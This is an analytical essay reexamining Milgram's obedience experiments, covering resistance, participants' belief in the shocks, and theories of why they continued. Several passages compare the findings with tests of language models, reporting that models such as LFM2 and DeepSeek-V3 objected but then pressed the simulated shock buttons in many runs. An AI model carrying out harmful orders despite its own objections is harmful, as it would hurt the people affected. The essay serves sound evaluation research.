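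The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% is also hard to interpret because disobedient participants left early and missed much of the later part of the session, when everyone broke the procedure more often. Suppose a teacher breaks the procedure in one of the first ten shock sequences and in 12 of the next 20. If he goes to the end, his rate is 13 in 30, or 43%. If he stops after the tenth shock, at 150 volts, his rate is 10%, although he ran the test the same way up to that point. Kaposi and Sumeghy compared standardized rates and counted only the shocks people gave, but unless the standardization also adjusts for voltage, some of the gap comes from session length.

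The same applies to the seven people who made no mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake in one sequence out of 20, on average, has a 60% chance of completing ten sequences without a mistake and a 21% chance of completing 30.

The figures for talking over the learner are better evidence because they compare participants at the same voltage. Robbins reports that obedient participants talked over the learner more often at every protest. So the two groups probably did treat the learner differently before either knew how the session would end.

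Kaposi and Sumeghy interpret the difference as a sign that the memory study, which was supposed to justify the shocks, had collapsed, leaving participants to carry out violence with no legitimate purpose. They argue that the experimenter contributed to this by silently letting the errors pass, which signalled that only the shocks mattered. They suggest that his silence worked as a form of coercive control, a term from research on domestic abuse for domination that doesn't need open threats.

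The counts support the first half of this account, at least as a description. By the later shocks, nobody in the room was running a proper memory test. But the counts don't show why. Petrova notes that the researchers acknowledge that recordings give no direct evidence of motives, and that anxiety, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping could each explain the violations. A man who reads the next question over a scream may want to hurt the learner, get the session over with, or avoid listening. He may also think the screams come from a tape recorder, which would give him little reason to wait for them to finish.

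The experimenter's silence is also ambiguous. He may have been following the script, which gave him nothing to say about procedural errors. One could test whether participants took his silence as permission by checking whether the few he did correct went back to the full procedure or stopped sooner.

This study doesn't support Pihlakas and Dagohoy's suggestion that the 65% may understate how willing people were to keep giving shocks. Talking over the learner might be a sign of eagerness, but it doesn't change how many people reached 450 volts. It also didn't produce extra shocks, because the learner's errors followed a fixed schedule, though the teachers didn't know that.

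Few text versions could use the 48.4% as a baseline, because the model would have to run all five steps itself, with a learner who can be interrupted. In many tests the surrounding program asks the questions and marks the answers, so the shock is the only step the model can get wrong.

### Resistance from people who went to the end

The obedience rate also does not show how hard many of the obedient participants tried to get out of the experiment. Hollander (2015), in *The repertoire of resistance*, transcribed 117 of the recordings and sorted the ways teachers resisted the experimenter. *The six forms of resistance shown by participants* (Jarrett, 2015) lists three indirect forms: silence or hesitation, exclamations such as curses, and laughter after an order. In the three open forms, teachers spoke to the learner, for instance to ask if he was happy to go on; questioned the experimenter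 or told him that the learner was in pain; or said that they themselves did not want to continue, which Hollander calls a "stop try".

Most participants, both defiant and obedient, used the indirect forms of resistance. The two groups differed most clearly in stop tries, which 98% of defiant participants made at least once, compared with 19% of those who went to 450 volts. Only defiant participants spoke to the learner in a way that gave him a say in whether the session continued. Hollander said in UW-Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* that defiant participants also seemed to resist earlier and in more varied ways. In *Power From the Ground Up*, Hollander (2024) later studied the first moment at which each participant openly resisted and found that open resistance was common among the obedient as well.

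The refusal rate depends on how refusal is defined. Condition 1 had 26 obedient and 14 defiant men. If Hollander's percentages held there, about five of the obedient men and nearly all of the defiant ones would have said at some point that they did not want to go on, or roughly 19 of 40. Counting anyone who said no at least once would therefore give a refusal rate of about 47%, compared with 35% under Milgram's rule.

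Some scholars think Milgram's rule misleads for this reason. *Acting otherwise*, a study of his archive, argues that the division into obedient and disobedient hides all but the most explicit resistance. Levine, in *Vital Ignored Truths in Milgram's Obedience to Authority Studies*, takes Milgram's side. Levine uses the word "dissent" for protest followed by compliance, and points out that it did nothing for the victim. This is hard to dispute as a description of the outcome, because a teacher's four objections would not have helped a learner who was really being shocked if the teacher then pressed the switch.

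Resistance matters when explaining obedience, however. People who hesitated, argued and asked to stop were not following orders automatically, and a theory of obedience has to explain why so many of them continued anyway.

### How the experimenter departed from the script

Under Milgram's written procedure, a teacher had refused only if he still would not go on after Prod 4. Scientific American describes a case that fits, that of a Dutch immigrant given the pseudonym Jan Rensaleer. When the experimenter told him at 255 volts that he had no other choice, he replied, "I do have a choice," and did not continue.

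Gibson, working from the recordings, found that participants in other sessions could draw the experimenter into bargaining over whether to continue, which sometimes took him far from the standard procedure. Perry reports in *Behind the Shock Machine* that the experimenter improvised and kept urging some people to continue after he had used all four prods. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, lists this lack of standardisation among the significant criticisms that gained ground after Milgram's archive opened.

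Smaller departures are easy to miss. In an article for The Open University, Kaposi reproduces an exchange from a session that had passed 400 volts. The learner has stopped answering, and the teacher wonders aloud whether he is all right. The experimenter says only "Please continue" instead of using the special prod for worries about injury. After a silence, the teacher announces 420 volts. Hollander's scheme would count the teacher's remark as open resistance, but Milgram's figures don't record it.

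Extra urging affects the baseline because a teacher who still refused after Prod 4, but gave in when the experimenter kept pressing, was counted as obedient. The 65% is therefore the share of people who continued under whatever pressure the experimenter applied, which was sometimes more than the four prods. Correcting it would require going through the recordings to mark the first point at which each teacher should have been allowed to leave.

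AI tests usually apply their rules strictly, which can make a model look less obedient by comparison. The rules may also differ. Pihlakas and Dagohoy allowed five prods for the entire session, so a model that refuses twice at one button has only three prods left for all the others. Milgram's experimenter went back to Prod 1 at each new objection, so a teacher could object at every switch from 150 volts upwards, give in each time, and still count as obedient. A model that did the same would run out of prods after a few buttons and count as having refused.

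### When a model objects and then complies

Language models often behave like the teachers who protested but continued. In the same tests, LFM2-24B-A2B first refused at about the ninth of the 12 buttons on average, but it pressed the twelfth in 28 of 30 runs. The experimenter had to insist about twice per run.

For a comparison with the 65%, a run in which the model objects but finishes has to count as obedience, because Milgram counted men who sweated, stuttered and asked to stop as obedient if they continued to the end. Counting objections as refusals for a model but not for people would make the model look safer than it is. The objections are still worth reporting separately. Researchers could compare the share of a model's completed runs that contain a request to stop with Hollander's 19%, provided they use his definition, which excludes hesitation and expressions of concern.

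*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), which prompted models to take on different personalities, shows that a separate figure for disobedience can reveal differences that the final level does not. GPT-4o stopped at almost the same average level in its baseline version (29.4) and in a highly conscientious one (29.2). Its *disobedience ratio*, the number of disobediences per subject divided by the average final level, was 0.46 in the baseline version and 0.29 in the conscientious one. The baseline version therefore disobeyed about 13 or 14 times per simulated subject, and the conscientious one about eight or nine times.

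A model's objections can also affect what it does next. DeepSeek-V3 never pressed the last button in 30 runs when Pihlakas and Dagohoy left its comments in the conversation, but it did so in 18 when they deleted the comments and kept only the record of its choices. Not all the comments were protests, and the researchers did not run significance tests, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Milgram's teachers could remember their own protests, so the runs that kept the comments are the fairer comparison.

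Milgram's teachers either pressed a switch or didn't, but a model's reply may need interpreting. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* had to add a separate step to classify each piece of free text as a shock or no shock, and strict formatting rules can cause refusals to be missed. Some replies also have no human equivalent. In a study that Ben-Zion described to CTech in *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, 79% of 80 runs went to 450 volts, but when a model declined on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. That instruction works as an extra prod that Milgram's teachers never heard. Researchers should report how many runs needed it and how many of those then went to 450 volts.

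## Checking whether participants believed the shocks were real

The measures described so far don't distinguish a man who pressed the 450-volt switch because he thought the screams were recorded from one who believed he was shocking a stranger. If most obedient participants thought the learner was safe, the 65% obedience rate is poor evidence of how many people will hurt someone when told to.

The *incredulity hypothesis* is the view that participants generally did not believe the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued for it in 1968, and Russell calls it the most resilient criticism of Milgram's method.

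### Orne and Holland's argument

Orne and Holland thought that the experimenter's own behavior gave the deception away. While a man in the next room complained about his heart and demanded to be let out, the experimenter calmly asked for the next question. Milgram interpreted this calm as the pressure of authority. Orne and Holland replied that it could equally be a "cue to the true state of affairs" (quoted in Brannigan, 2021, *The Use and Misuse of the Experimental Method in Social Psychology*). People assume that a university will not let a volunteer come to serious harm, and the experimenter, a member of its staff, seemed unworried. One obedient participant, quoted by Russell, reasoned that "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble" by doing someone real physical damage.

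Other parts of the procedure were odd too. Brannigan points out that the study didn't need a volunteer as teacher, since the experimenter could have read out the words himself. Mantel, who is often cited for repeating the experiment, called it "basically preposterous", partly because nobody could have learned the list in the time available.

Brannigan also finds support in the obedience rates, which fell from nearly 100% in the silent pilots to 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the plate. In Brannigan's explanation, people stopped once they could no longer explain away the evidence of harm. But the same pattern would appear if everyone believed in the shocks and simply found it harder to hurt a person they could see and touch. Condition 2 also fits Brannigan's explanation badly, because shouts and screams should be much better evidence of pain than pounding on a wall,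 yet adding them lowered the number who obeyed by only one person in 40.

The pilots give a little evidence against the hypothesis. According to Russell, Milgram's students ran the first pilot in November 1960 with weak acting and a fake-looking shock generator, and 60% of participants finished. Milgram suspected that some of them were not fooled. He then built a machine that could deceive electrical engineers, chose his actors carefully and added the sample shock, and 65% finished in Condition 1. If disbelief had been the main reason for continuing, better staging should have lowered the rate. The comparison is weak, though, because Milgram was also changing the procedure to increase obedience. For example, the students' participants could see the learner through a translucent screen, which Milgram replaced with a wall.

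### What participants reported afterwards

Milgram later sent his participants a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had believed the shocks were real. Brannigan counts 658 replies. The shares below come from Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, except for the third row, which is the share left over after adding up the other rows.

| What the participant reported | Share |
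|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 56.1% |
| Had some doubts but thought he was probably getting them | 24.0% |
| Was unsure, or thought he was probably not getting them | 17.5% |
| Was certain he was not getting them | 2.4% |

Milgram added the top two rows and cited the total, 80.1%, in his reply to Orne and Holland. Brannigan counts the deception as successful only for the top row and stresses that over 40% of participants were less than sure. Milgram and Brannigan agree about the data but classify the participants with "some doubts" differently.

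Whether the doubters were the ones who obeyed matters more. Milgram had an assistant, Taketo Murata, compare each participant's stated belief with the shocks he gave, but never published the result. Gina Perry found the analysis in the archive at Yale and reanalysed it with Brannigan and colleagues in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of 23 conditions, the people who fully believed gave lower shocks on average than everyone else. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 100.

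Murata made the comparison separately for each condition, which helps because a link across the whole sample could have come from differences between the scripts alone. Some conditions were probably more convincing than others, and they also differed in how hard it was to refuse. But the count of 18 gives only the direction of the difference in each condition, not its size.

The size can be worked out roughly for the sample as a whole. Brannigan reports that 62.5% of defiant participants fully believed, against 48% of obedient ones. In Dolan (2019), *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, the share of defiant participants is 56%. (Dolan counts 656 questionnaires instead of 658, which makes no practical difference.) Those percentages imply approximately these numbers of people:

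| | Went to 450 volts | Refused | Obedience rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed | 139 | 230 | 38% |
| Everyone else | 151 | 138 | 52% |
| All who replied | 290 | 368 | 44% |

Among full believers, 230 people (62%) defied the experimenter and 139 obeyed, so the odds of defiance were 1.65. Among everyone else, 138 (48%) defied and 151 obeyed, so the odds were 0.91. Full believers therefore had about 1.8 times the odds of defiance. Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter, which readers could easily mistake for a ratio of the two percentages. Her figure is probably an odds ratio from a different comparison, perhaps with a more sceptical group than "everyone else".

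### Counting only the full believers

Restricting the sample to full believers lowers the obedience rate from 44% to 38%. Perry had earlier estimated in her book, which Smeulers cites, that a third of full believers obeyed. Either figure supports Perry's point that most people who fully believed in the shocks refused at some stage. But most people in the whole sample also refused, and well over a hundred participants who said they had fully believed still went to the end. Smeulers concludes that "almost half" would still have continued if the serious doubters were left out, which is somewhat too high if the rate for the whole sample is 44%.

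These figures combine all the conditions, so they can't replace the 65% for Condition 1. If 56% of the participants in Condition 1 fully believed the shocks were real, and their odds of refusing were again 1.8 times those of the others, the 65% would combine a rate of about 59% among full believers with about 72% among the rest. Counting only full believers would again lower the rate by about six percentage points, which is much less than the uncertainty from having only 40 participants.

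The 38% obedience rate covers only participants who reported afterwards that they had believed the shocks were real. What a participant did during the experiment could have affected his answer, so even this figure can't be treated as the rate Milgram would have found if he had deceived everyone.

In a note on Murata's analysis, Milgram objected that participants were more likely to claim afterwards that they had suspected a trick. Obedient participants had a strong motive to do so, since a man who knew the shocks were fake had done nothing wrong. Of the 290 obedient participants, 139 said they had fully believed the shocks were real. About 181 would have said so if they had matched the rate among defiant participants. So if 42 obedient participants, about one in seven, had fully believed but reported some doubt, belief made no difference to obedience.

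Obeying could also have given participants honest reasons to doubt the shocks. Someone who refused to go beyond 150 volts had pressed ten switches and heard one long protest. Someone who went to 450 volts pressed another 20, and had more time to notice that the experimenter never looked worried or that the voice sounded recorded. He may have believed the shocks were real at 150 volts and stopped believing at 345, in which case his doubts can't explain why he ignored the protest at 150.

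Both of these effects remove obedient people from the group of full believers, so 38% is too low. If they are the main source of error, the obedience rate among deceived participants across Milgram's conditions is between 38% and 44%. Believers may also have differed from sceptics in other ways, which would affect the rate less predictably. Perhaps people who readily believe a stranger's cries are also more easily moved by them, and sceptics would have gone to the end even if they had believed the shocks were real. The questionnaires also cover only 658 of the 780 participants.

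### Believing in pain but not in harm

Milgram's staff interviewed participants within minutes of each session ending, long before the questionnaire. In *Normalizing trust*, Hollander and Turowetz (2017) examined 91 recordings of these interviews from several conditions. Participants often described the situation as uncomfortable but basically harmless. Hollander and Turowetz found four recurring explanations for continuing, all more common among obedient participants, and three for stopping. According to Dolan, most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying they had not believed the learner was really being harmed.

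Jarrett (2017) reported these findings for the British Psychological Society under a headline saying that most participants had "realised" the experiments were not really dangerous. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The recordings capture what people said once they had something to justify, so they cannot show what a participant had realised at 300 volts. Defiant participants also had less to justify, which may be why they gave each of the four explanations less often, whatever they had believed.

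The word "harmed" is ambiguous too. A participant who said the learner was not being harmed might have meant that there were no shocks, or that the shocks hurt but would not injure him. The experimenter's scripted reply to worries about injury encouraged the second belief. *A truth that does not always speak its name* (Haslam and Reicher, 2018) describes the participants' answers as trust that the experimenter would not let them inflict serious harm. Someone with that trust could still fully believe he was giving painful shocks, so the interviews don't contradict the 56.1%.

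The staff may even have suggested this explanation to participants. Russell reports that in the first 18 conditions, staff generally told participants afterwards that the labels on the machine were meant for small animals and that the learner had been in less pain than it seemed. Anyone who heard this before explaining his behavior already had a reason to call the shocks harmless.

For a human baseline, the difference between pain and injury matters more than whether every participant was fooled. A teacher who expected pain but no injury was still willing to hurt a man who was demanding to be let out, but this doesn't show that he would have maimed or killed someone on request. Researchers therefore ask more of a model than Milgram asked of his participants if the model learns that the shocks will cause lasting damage, or if nobody gives it the experimenter's reassurance.

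### Distress as evidence of belief

John Doris, Laura Niemi and Edouard Machery defended Milgram in 2024 against the incredulity hypothesis, which holds that participants did not believe the shocks were real. They argue that this hypothesis cannot easily explain how people behaved in Milgram's sessions and in the many repetitions, and that it fits poorly with what participants reported. Their defense allows for some participants not being fooled, as long as disbelief was not the general rule.

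The participants' distress is the most vivid evidence that they believed the shocks were real. Milgram's 1963 paper reports nervous laughter in 14 of the 40 men and uncontrollable seizures in three. Alan Elms, his research assistant, watched about 100 participants from behind a two-way mirror in the first summer, and recalled that he and Milgram were astonished by how emotionally involved they became. Some stayed upset long after leaving. Brannigan, drawing on Perry's research, describes one man who shook so badly that he wasn't sure he could drive home, and another who checked the newspaper's death notices for fear that he had killed the learner. The second man probably wouldn't have checked if he had known the learner was an actor.

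Distress is a less reliable sign of belief in milder cases. Bill Menold, another participant in Brannigan's account, could not tell whether the study was a sham and still found it "unbelievably stressful". His stress may have come partly from that uncertainty and partly from having to argue with a scientist. Calm doesn't prove disbelief, either. An obedient participant whom Milgram calls Mr. Batta reported months later that he had fully believed in the shocks and that the experiment had not bothered him at all.

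Mel Slater and colleagues tested the link between belief and distress in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). They had 34 people give a memory test to a computer-animated woman and shock her for wrong answers. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her protest, while the other 11 communicated with her only through text. Everyone knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real, but the people who saw and heard her tended to respond as if both were real, in their reported feelings and in physical signs of stress.

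This weakens the argument from distress, because people can evidently be distressed about someone they know is imaginary. The results also create a problem for the incredulity hypothesis, because if knowing that nobody is in pain were enough to make people continue, everyone should have finished. All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, but only 17 of the 23 who saw and heard the woman did (74%). The Wilson interval for 17 of 23 runs from 54% to 87%, so the experiment can't show whether certain disbelief produces more obedience than Milgram's 65%. It does show that some people stop even when there is nobody to hurt, so refusing doesn't prove that a participant believed the shocks were real.

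### Participants' own reports and later repetitions

The self-reports that Doris, Niemi and Machery cite are strong evidence against the claim that hardly any participants were fooled. More than half said they had fully believed the shocks were real, even though obedient participants had strong reason to say they hadn't. Critics who use the questionnaire to show that doubters obeyed more also can't easily dismiss it when most people report belief. Milgram was inconsistent in the opposite direction, since he quoted the 80.1% in his own defence but discounted Murata's analysis of the same answers.

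Repetitions of Milgram's experiment are harder to interpret as evidence that participants believed the shocks were real. Smeulers cites a count of more than 3,000 participants in 12 countries, with results like Milgram's. This suggests that bad acting at Yale wasn't the source of disbelief, because if it were, other laboratories with other actors should have obtained different obedience rates. But Orne and Holland objected to the experiment's design. A repetition that keeps the calm experimenter and the impossible memory test also keeps the clues that might make people suspicious, so the 3,000 participants could have shared the same suspicion.

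A version with real shocks would avoid this problem. Russell quotes an undated note in which Milgram considered paying an informed volunteer about $100 to receive them, and guessed that it would make "little or no difference" to the results. In *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim* (1972), Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy they could see. Seven of the 13 men and all 13 women went to the end. Disbelief does not explain that result well, but the sample was small, and people may be more willing to hurt an animal than a person.

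Doris and his co-authors also made their case in a Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, concluding that Milgram's work and conclusions "still stand". A blog post, *On Milgram Experiments* (2024), quotes this verdict and rejects it. The verdict is well supported as a reply to the claim that participants generally saw through the deception. But it is too sweeping if it includes Milgram's claim that, with few exceptions, participants believed the shocks were real, since roughly one in five reported serious doubts or outright disbelief.

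### Whether doubt excuses a participant

Russell, developing an argument he made earlier with Robert Gregory, thinks both sides have required more belief than necessary. Milgram believed his experiment would fail unless participants were convinced the shocks were real, but Russell thinks it was enough that they could not be sure. The wall hid the learner, so a participant who suspected a trick could not check, and the safe course was to stop because he would be seriously hurting someone if he was wrong.

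Some participants reasoned this way. In Condition 24, where the learner was a friend or relative, one man told the experimenter that he didn't believe the shocks were real. The experimenter departed from his script and asked why, in that case, he didn't continue. The man answered, "I can't take that chance." On Russell's view, the obedience rate is the share of people who *would* take that chance, whatever they suspected. Only 2.4% of participants said they were certain that there were no shocks, so the argument applies to nearly all of them.

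This answers only part of Orne and Holland's criticism, although Russell concludes that it answers all of it. It explains why a doubter who continued may still deserve blame, but how much blame depends on how strong his doubts were. A man who thought the shocks were almost certainly real and a man who thought there was a one-in-fifty chance they were real both risked someone else's safety, and the obedience rate counts them equally. Drivers and surgeons accept small risks to other people every day. The participant Orne and Holland describe did not think he was taking a risk, because he trusted the university to have made the procedure safe.

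Researchers who use the 65% should therefore describe it as the share of people who continued under varying degrees of belief, not as the share willing to injure someone. A model may also doubt the shocks, because it may recognise the experiment. Researchers who want to allow for this should ask whether it believed the shocks were real only after the last switch or the refusal, since asking earlier could change what it does. They should then report the obedience rate for all runs beside the rate for runs in which the model answered that it believed, because that answer, like a participant's, may be an excuse.

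## Deciding why participants continued

Doubts about the shocks can't explain every participant's obedience, since about 139 of those who went to 450 volts said they had fully believed the shocks were real. Participants' reasons for continuing matter for a comparison with AI because two groups with the same obedience rate may behave very differently once the orders or the stated purpose change. Milgram thought participants continued because they stopped feeling responsible for their actions. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think they continued because they believed in the experimenter's research.

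### Milgram's agentic state

Milgram's explanation was that a person who accepts someone's authority enters an *agentic state*. He no longer sees himself as responsible for his actions and becomes "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" (Milgram, 1974, quoted in *Engaged followership and toxic science* by Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022). He may still try hard to do well at the job the authority has given him.

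Milgram concluded that people gave the shocks "out of a sense of obligation" (quoted in Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015, *Shock Treatment*). The differences between conditions gave him some support. Teachers who could choose the shocks mostly kept them low. When an apparently ordinary man gave the orders, all 20 teachers stopped, which suggests that teachers obeyed the experimenter because of his position. Fred Prozi, who went on to 450 volts after the experimenter accepted responsibility, is probably the best illustration of Milgram's theory.

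This evidence shows that obedience depended on who gave the orders, which is consistent with almost any explanation. It doesn't show that the teachers had stopped feeling responsible. Prozi repeatedly asked about responsibility, which he would have had little reason to do if he had already handed it over. Haslam and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis which found that differences in obedience between conditions did not match how much each condition encouraged people to give up responsibility.

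Critics often add that the teachers clearly paid attention to the learner, because they argued on his behalf and tended to refuse when he protested. This is strong evidence against the version of the theory in which people under authority stop paying attention to the consequences of their actions. It is weaker evidence against Milgram's definition, which concerns responsibility, because a teacher could know that the learner was suffering and still hold the experimenter responsible.

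The psychologists who defended Milgram in Scientific American rely on a similar idea, Albert Bandura's theory that people who carry out immoral orders avoid condemning themselves by shifting the blame to whoever gave the orders. But people can also shift blame afterwards, so a participant who later said he was only following orders may have been describing what he thought at 300 volts or giving an excuse he came up with after the experiment.

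### Identification with the experimenter or the learner

Reicher and Haslam's alternative is *engaged followership*. On this view, the experimenter and the learner make opposite demands, and the teacher's choice depends on which of them he identifies with more. Identifying with someone here means seeing him as a member of one's own group, working for a shared goal. The teacher continues if he identifies mainly with the experimenter, as a representative of science, and stops if he identifies mainly with the learner, as a fellow member of the general public. Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that participants always identified with both to some degree, which is why the choice distressed them.

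An engaged follower knows that he is causing harm but thinks the cause is worth it. He doesn't have to like the experimenter personally. Fewer people went to the end when the experimenter was out of the room, or when the learner was a friend or in the same room. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney use the theory to explain these results. They argue that the experimenter's absence weakened participants' tie to him, and that having the learner in the same room, or having a friend as the learner, strengthened their tie to the learner. They also report that Milgram wondered in his private notebooks whether "cooperation" would be a better word than "obedience".

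The two theories differ most over initiative. Someone in an agentic state does what he is told, while an engaged follower should also do things nobody has asked for if they help the cause. Milgram compared his teachers with Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews, whom Hannah Arendt had portrayed as a dutiful bureaucrat. Haslam and Reicher cite later historians who found that Eichmann worked out many of the practical details himself and defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough. Haslam and Reicher acknowledge that a teacher who could only press a switch had little opportunity to show such initiative, so Milgram's obedience rates can't be used to test this difference.

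### Ratings of identification

Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, tested the theory by asking outsiders to rate Milgram's conditions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, the raters were 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students who had not yet learned about the experiments. They heard a short description of the standard procedure and details of 15 variants. For each variant, they judged how strongly participants would identify with the experimenter and the scientific community, and how strongly with the learner and the general community.

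Across the 15 variants, obedience rose with ratings of identification with the experimenter and fell with ratings of identification with the learner. Both correlations were strong, as was the correlation between obedience and the difference between the two ratings.

The academics may have known the results, so the students' ratings are better evidence. But the students could have guessed the results. Someone who hears that the experimenter leaves the room can tell that refusing will be easier, and may then give a low rating for identification because it seems to fit. Without knowing the results, Milgram's psychiatrists correctly predicted where most refusals would come.

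The ratings also describe conditions, not the participants. Another thousand raters would make the 15 averages more precise but would still leave only 15 conditions to compare. Ratings of how awkward it would be to walk out might correlate with the obedience rates just as closely, because several of the changes that weaken a participant's tie to the experimenter also make it easier to leave.

*Shock Treatment* came closer to measuring identification in participants. A film director helped 14 professional actors develop characters, and the actors then took part in character without knowing what the experiment involved. Seven were tested with the heart-trouble script, and the other seven were divided among four variants. All 14 continued to at least 195 volts, and their last shocks averaged 301 volts. Afterwards they rated how much their character had identified with the experimenter and with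 the learner, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Correlation with the highest shock given | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with the experimenter | .36 | .21 |
| Identification with the learner | −.59 | .03 |
| Experimenter minus learner | .56 | .04 |

The difference between the two ratings predicted the shocks, as the theory requires, but most of the evidence came from identification with the learner. Identification with the experimenter, the more distinctive part of the theory, had no statistically significant effect on its own. With only 14 people, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −.21 to .75, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a strong effect.

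The actors also gave their ratings after the session. An actor whose character had just refused to hurt the learner might report more sympathy for the learner because of the refusal. The ratings would then be partly a result of the refusal and would not show what caused it.

### Orders and the fourth prod

Milgram defined a command as a description of an action plus insistence that someone carry it out. A request lacks the insistence. Gibson (2019), in *Obedience without orders*, points out that "Please continue" is a request by this definition. Several researchers now regard Prod 4, "You have no other choice, you must go on", as the only plain order among the four prods, and participants rarely continued after hearing it.

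Jerry Burger, Zachary Girgis and Caroline Manning looked at how people responded to each prod in Burger's partial replication, which stopped at 150 volts. After Prod 1, 64% continued, compared with 46% after Prod 2, 10% after Prod 3 and nobody after Prod 4. Gibson had earlier checked two of Milgram's own conditions, in which the experimenter used Prod 4 on 23 people. Two gave further shocks, and one of them went to 450 volts. In *Shock Treatment*, ten actors heard Prod 4. One replied, "Everybody's got a choice, mate," and nine of the ten stopped immediately.

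Critics argue that if the teachers continued because they wanted to follow orders, Prod 4, the clearest order, should have worked best. However, the experimenter used Prod 4 only on people who had just resisted three other prods, who were the least likely to give in to any prod.

This effect alone can make the success rate fall steeply, even if all four prods are equally persuasive. Suppose 100 teachers object, ten of them have firmly decided to stop, and each of the other 90 has a 70% chance of giving in to any prod. Prod 1 would succeed with 63% of those who heard it, Prod 2 with 51%, Prod 3 with 31% and Prod 4 with 14%.

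Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, removed this problem by giving each participant only one of the prods, chosen at random. In their online study, 100 participants looked at 30 pictures of groups of people and had to pick one of five insulting words to describe each group. This was easy at first, when the group was the Ku Klux Klan, but the groups became gradually more pleasant, ending with a family walking in a park. After each choice, the participant saw the prod above two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

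| Prod | Average last picture | Reached the last picture | Completed the questionnaire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Please continue" | 21.7 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| 2. "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| 3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 4. "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 11 of 25 (44%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

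Prod 2 did best on all three measures. In a separate test, 25 people had classified the prods, and they called Prod 2 a reference to the needs of science more often than any other prod. Haslam and colleagues conclude that people continue in order to advance a cause they identify with, and that they "do not naturally obey orders".

Support for the second half of that conclusion depends on the measure. Prod 4 had the lowest average, but more people reached the last picture with it than with Prod 1, the polite request. Reaching the last picture is the measure closest to Milgram's obedience rate. The averages imply that people who stopped before the end did so around picture 11 with Prod 4 and picture 19 with Prod 1, so the order may have made some people quit early while others finished. Over all 100 participants, the correlation between how much a prod resembled an order and whether someone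 reached the last picture was .05, which is close to zero.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of appealing to science from the effect of giving any reason at all. The prods that people most often classed as references to science were also those they most often classed as justifications, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of exactly 1. A reason unrelated to science, such as "We need to finish by five o'clock", might have worked as well as "The experiment requires that you continue".

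The setting also made Prod 4 less likely to work. Participants who read that they had no choice could see a "Click to Stop" button just below. Nobody protested or asked them to stop, either, so one of the two voices in Reicher and Haslam's theory was missing.

### Obedience without direct orders

Gibson accepts that Prod 4 failed but rejects the conclusion that Milgram's experiments were not about obedience. In Gibson's view, people can obey an authority without hearing a direct order, because the whole situation makes clear what is expected of them. The experimenter needed the prods only when these unspoken expectations no longer kept participants going. Participants who never objected did not hear Prod 4, so its failure reveals little about why they continued.

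Gibson transcribed one such session from Condition 4, in which the teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a shock plate. This teacher never openly resisted. When the learner refused to touch the plate and the experimenter asked the teacher to push his hand down, the teacher asked only whether he should repeat the question. At 450 volts, he asked if he should start from the beginning. The experimenter mostly said "please" to the teacher, but told the learner that he "must" touch the plate. If only forceful commands count as orders, the teacher did everything the experimenter wanted without being given any.

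*Meta-Milgram* also makes it hard to dismiss the effect of orders altogether, since only 12% of teachers went to the end when nobody told them to raise the shocks. This is compatible with the failure of Prod 4, because the original instruction told teachers what their job was, while Prod 4 tried to overrule people who had already decided to stop. Engaged followership can also explain the 12%, since a teacher who wanted to help the research had no reason to give 450 volts if the experimenter hadn't asked for it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that insisting on obedience rarely changed the minds of people who had already resisted several times, but not the broader claim that orders don't work.

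### Whether a worthier cause produces more obedience

Participants' comments in Milgram's archive at Yale suggest that many valued the research. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) examined these comments in *'Happy to have been of service'* and were most struck by how glad people were to have taken part. One participant wrote that Milgram should continue his experiments "as long as good can come of them". Haslam and colleagues attribute this attitude to the experimenter's success in persuading people that they were contributing to progress.

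Participants wrote their comments after Milgram had explained the study and praised them for helping science despite their own discomfort. A man who had wanted to leave throughout the session could have become enthusiastic when he learned that nobody had been hurt and that his behavior was scientifically valuable. The comments are therefore much weaker evidence of why people continued than of how they later came to terms with what they had done.

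A better test is to change the cause that participants are told the study serves and see whether they go further. Birney and colleagues did this with the same 30 pictures and insulting words. They told some participants that the study would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They expected neuroscience to seem more scientific and so to keep people going longer.

In Study 1, with 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group completed 22.8 pictures on average and the social science group 18.1. In Study 2, Birney and colleagues used paid volunteers from the general public and found a smaller gap, 27.5 against 25.8, which was just statistically significant (p = .043). But they had excluded 124 of the 520 participants because their comments showed that they had misunderstood the task or left it unclear whether they had understood it. The gap disappeared when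 Birney and colleagues included everyone. In Study 3, with 382 participants, they found no significant difference.

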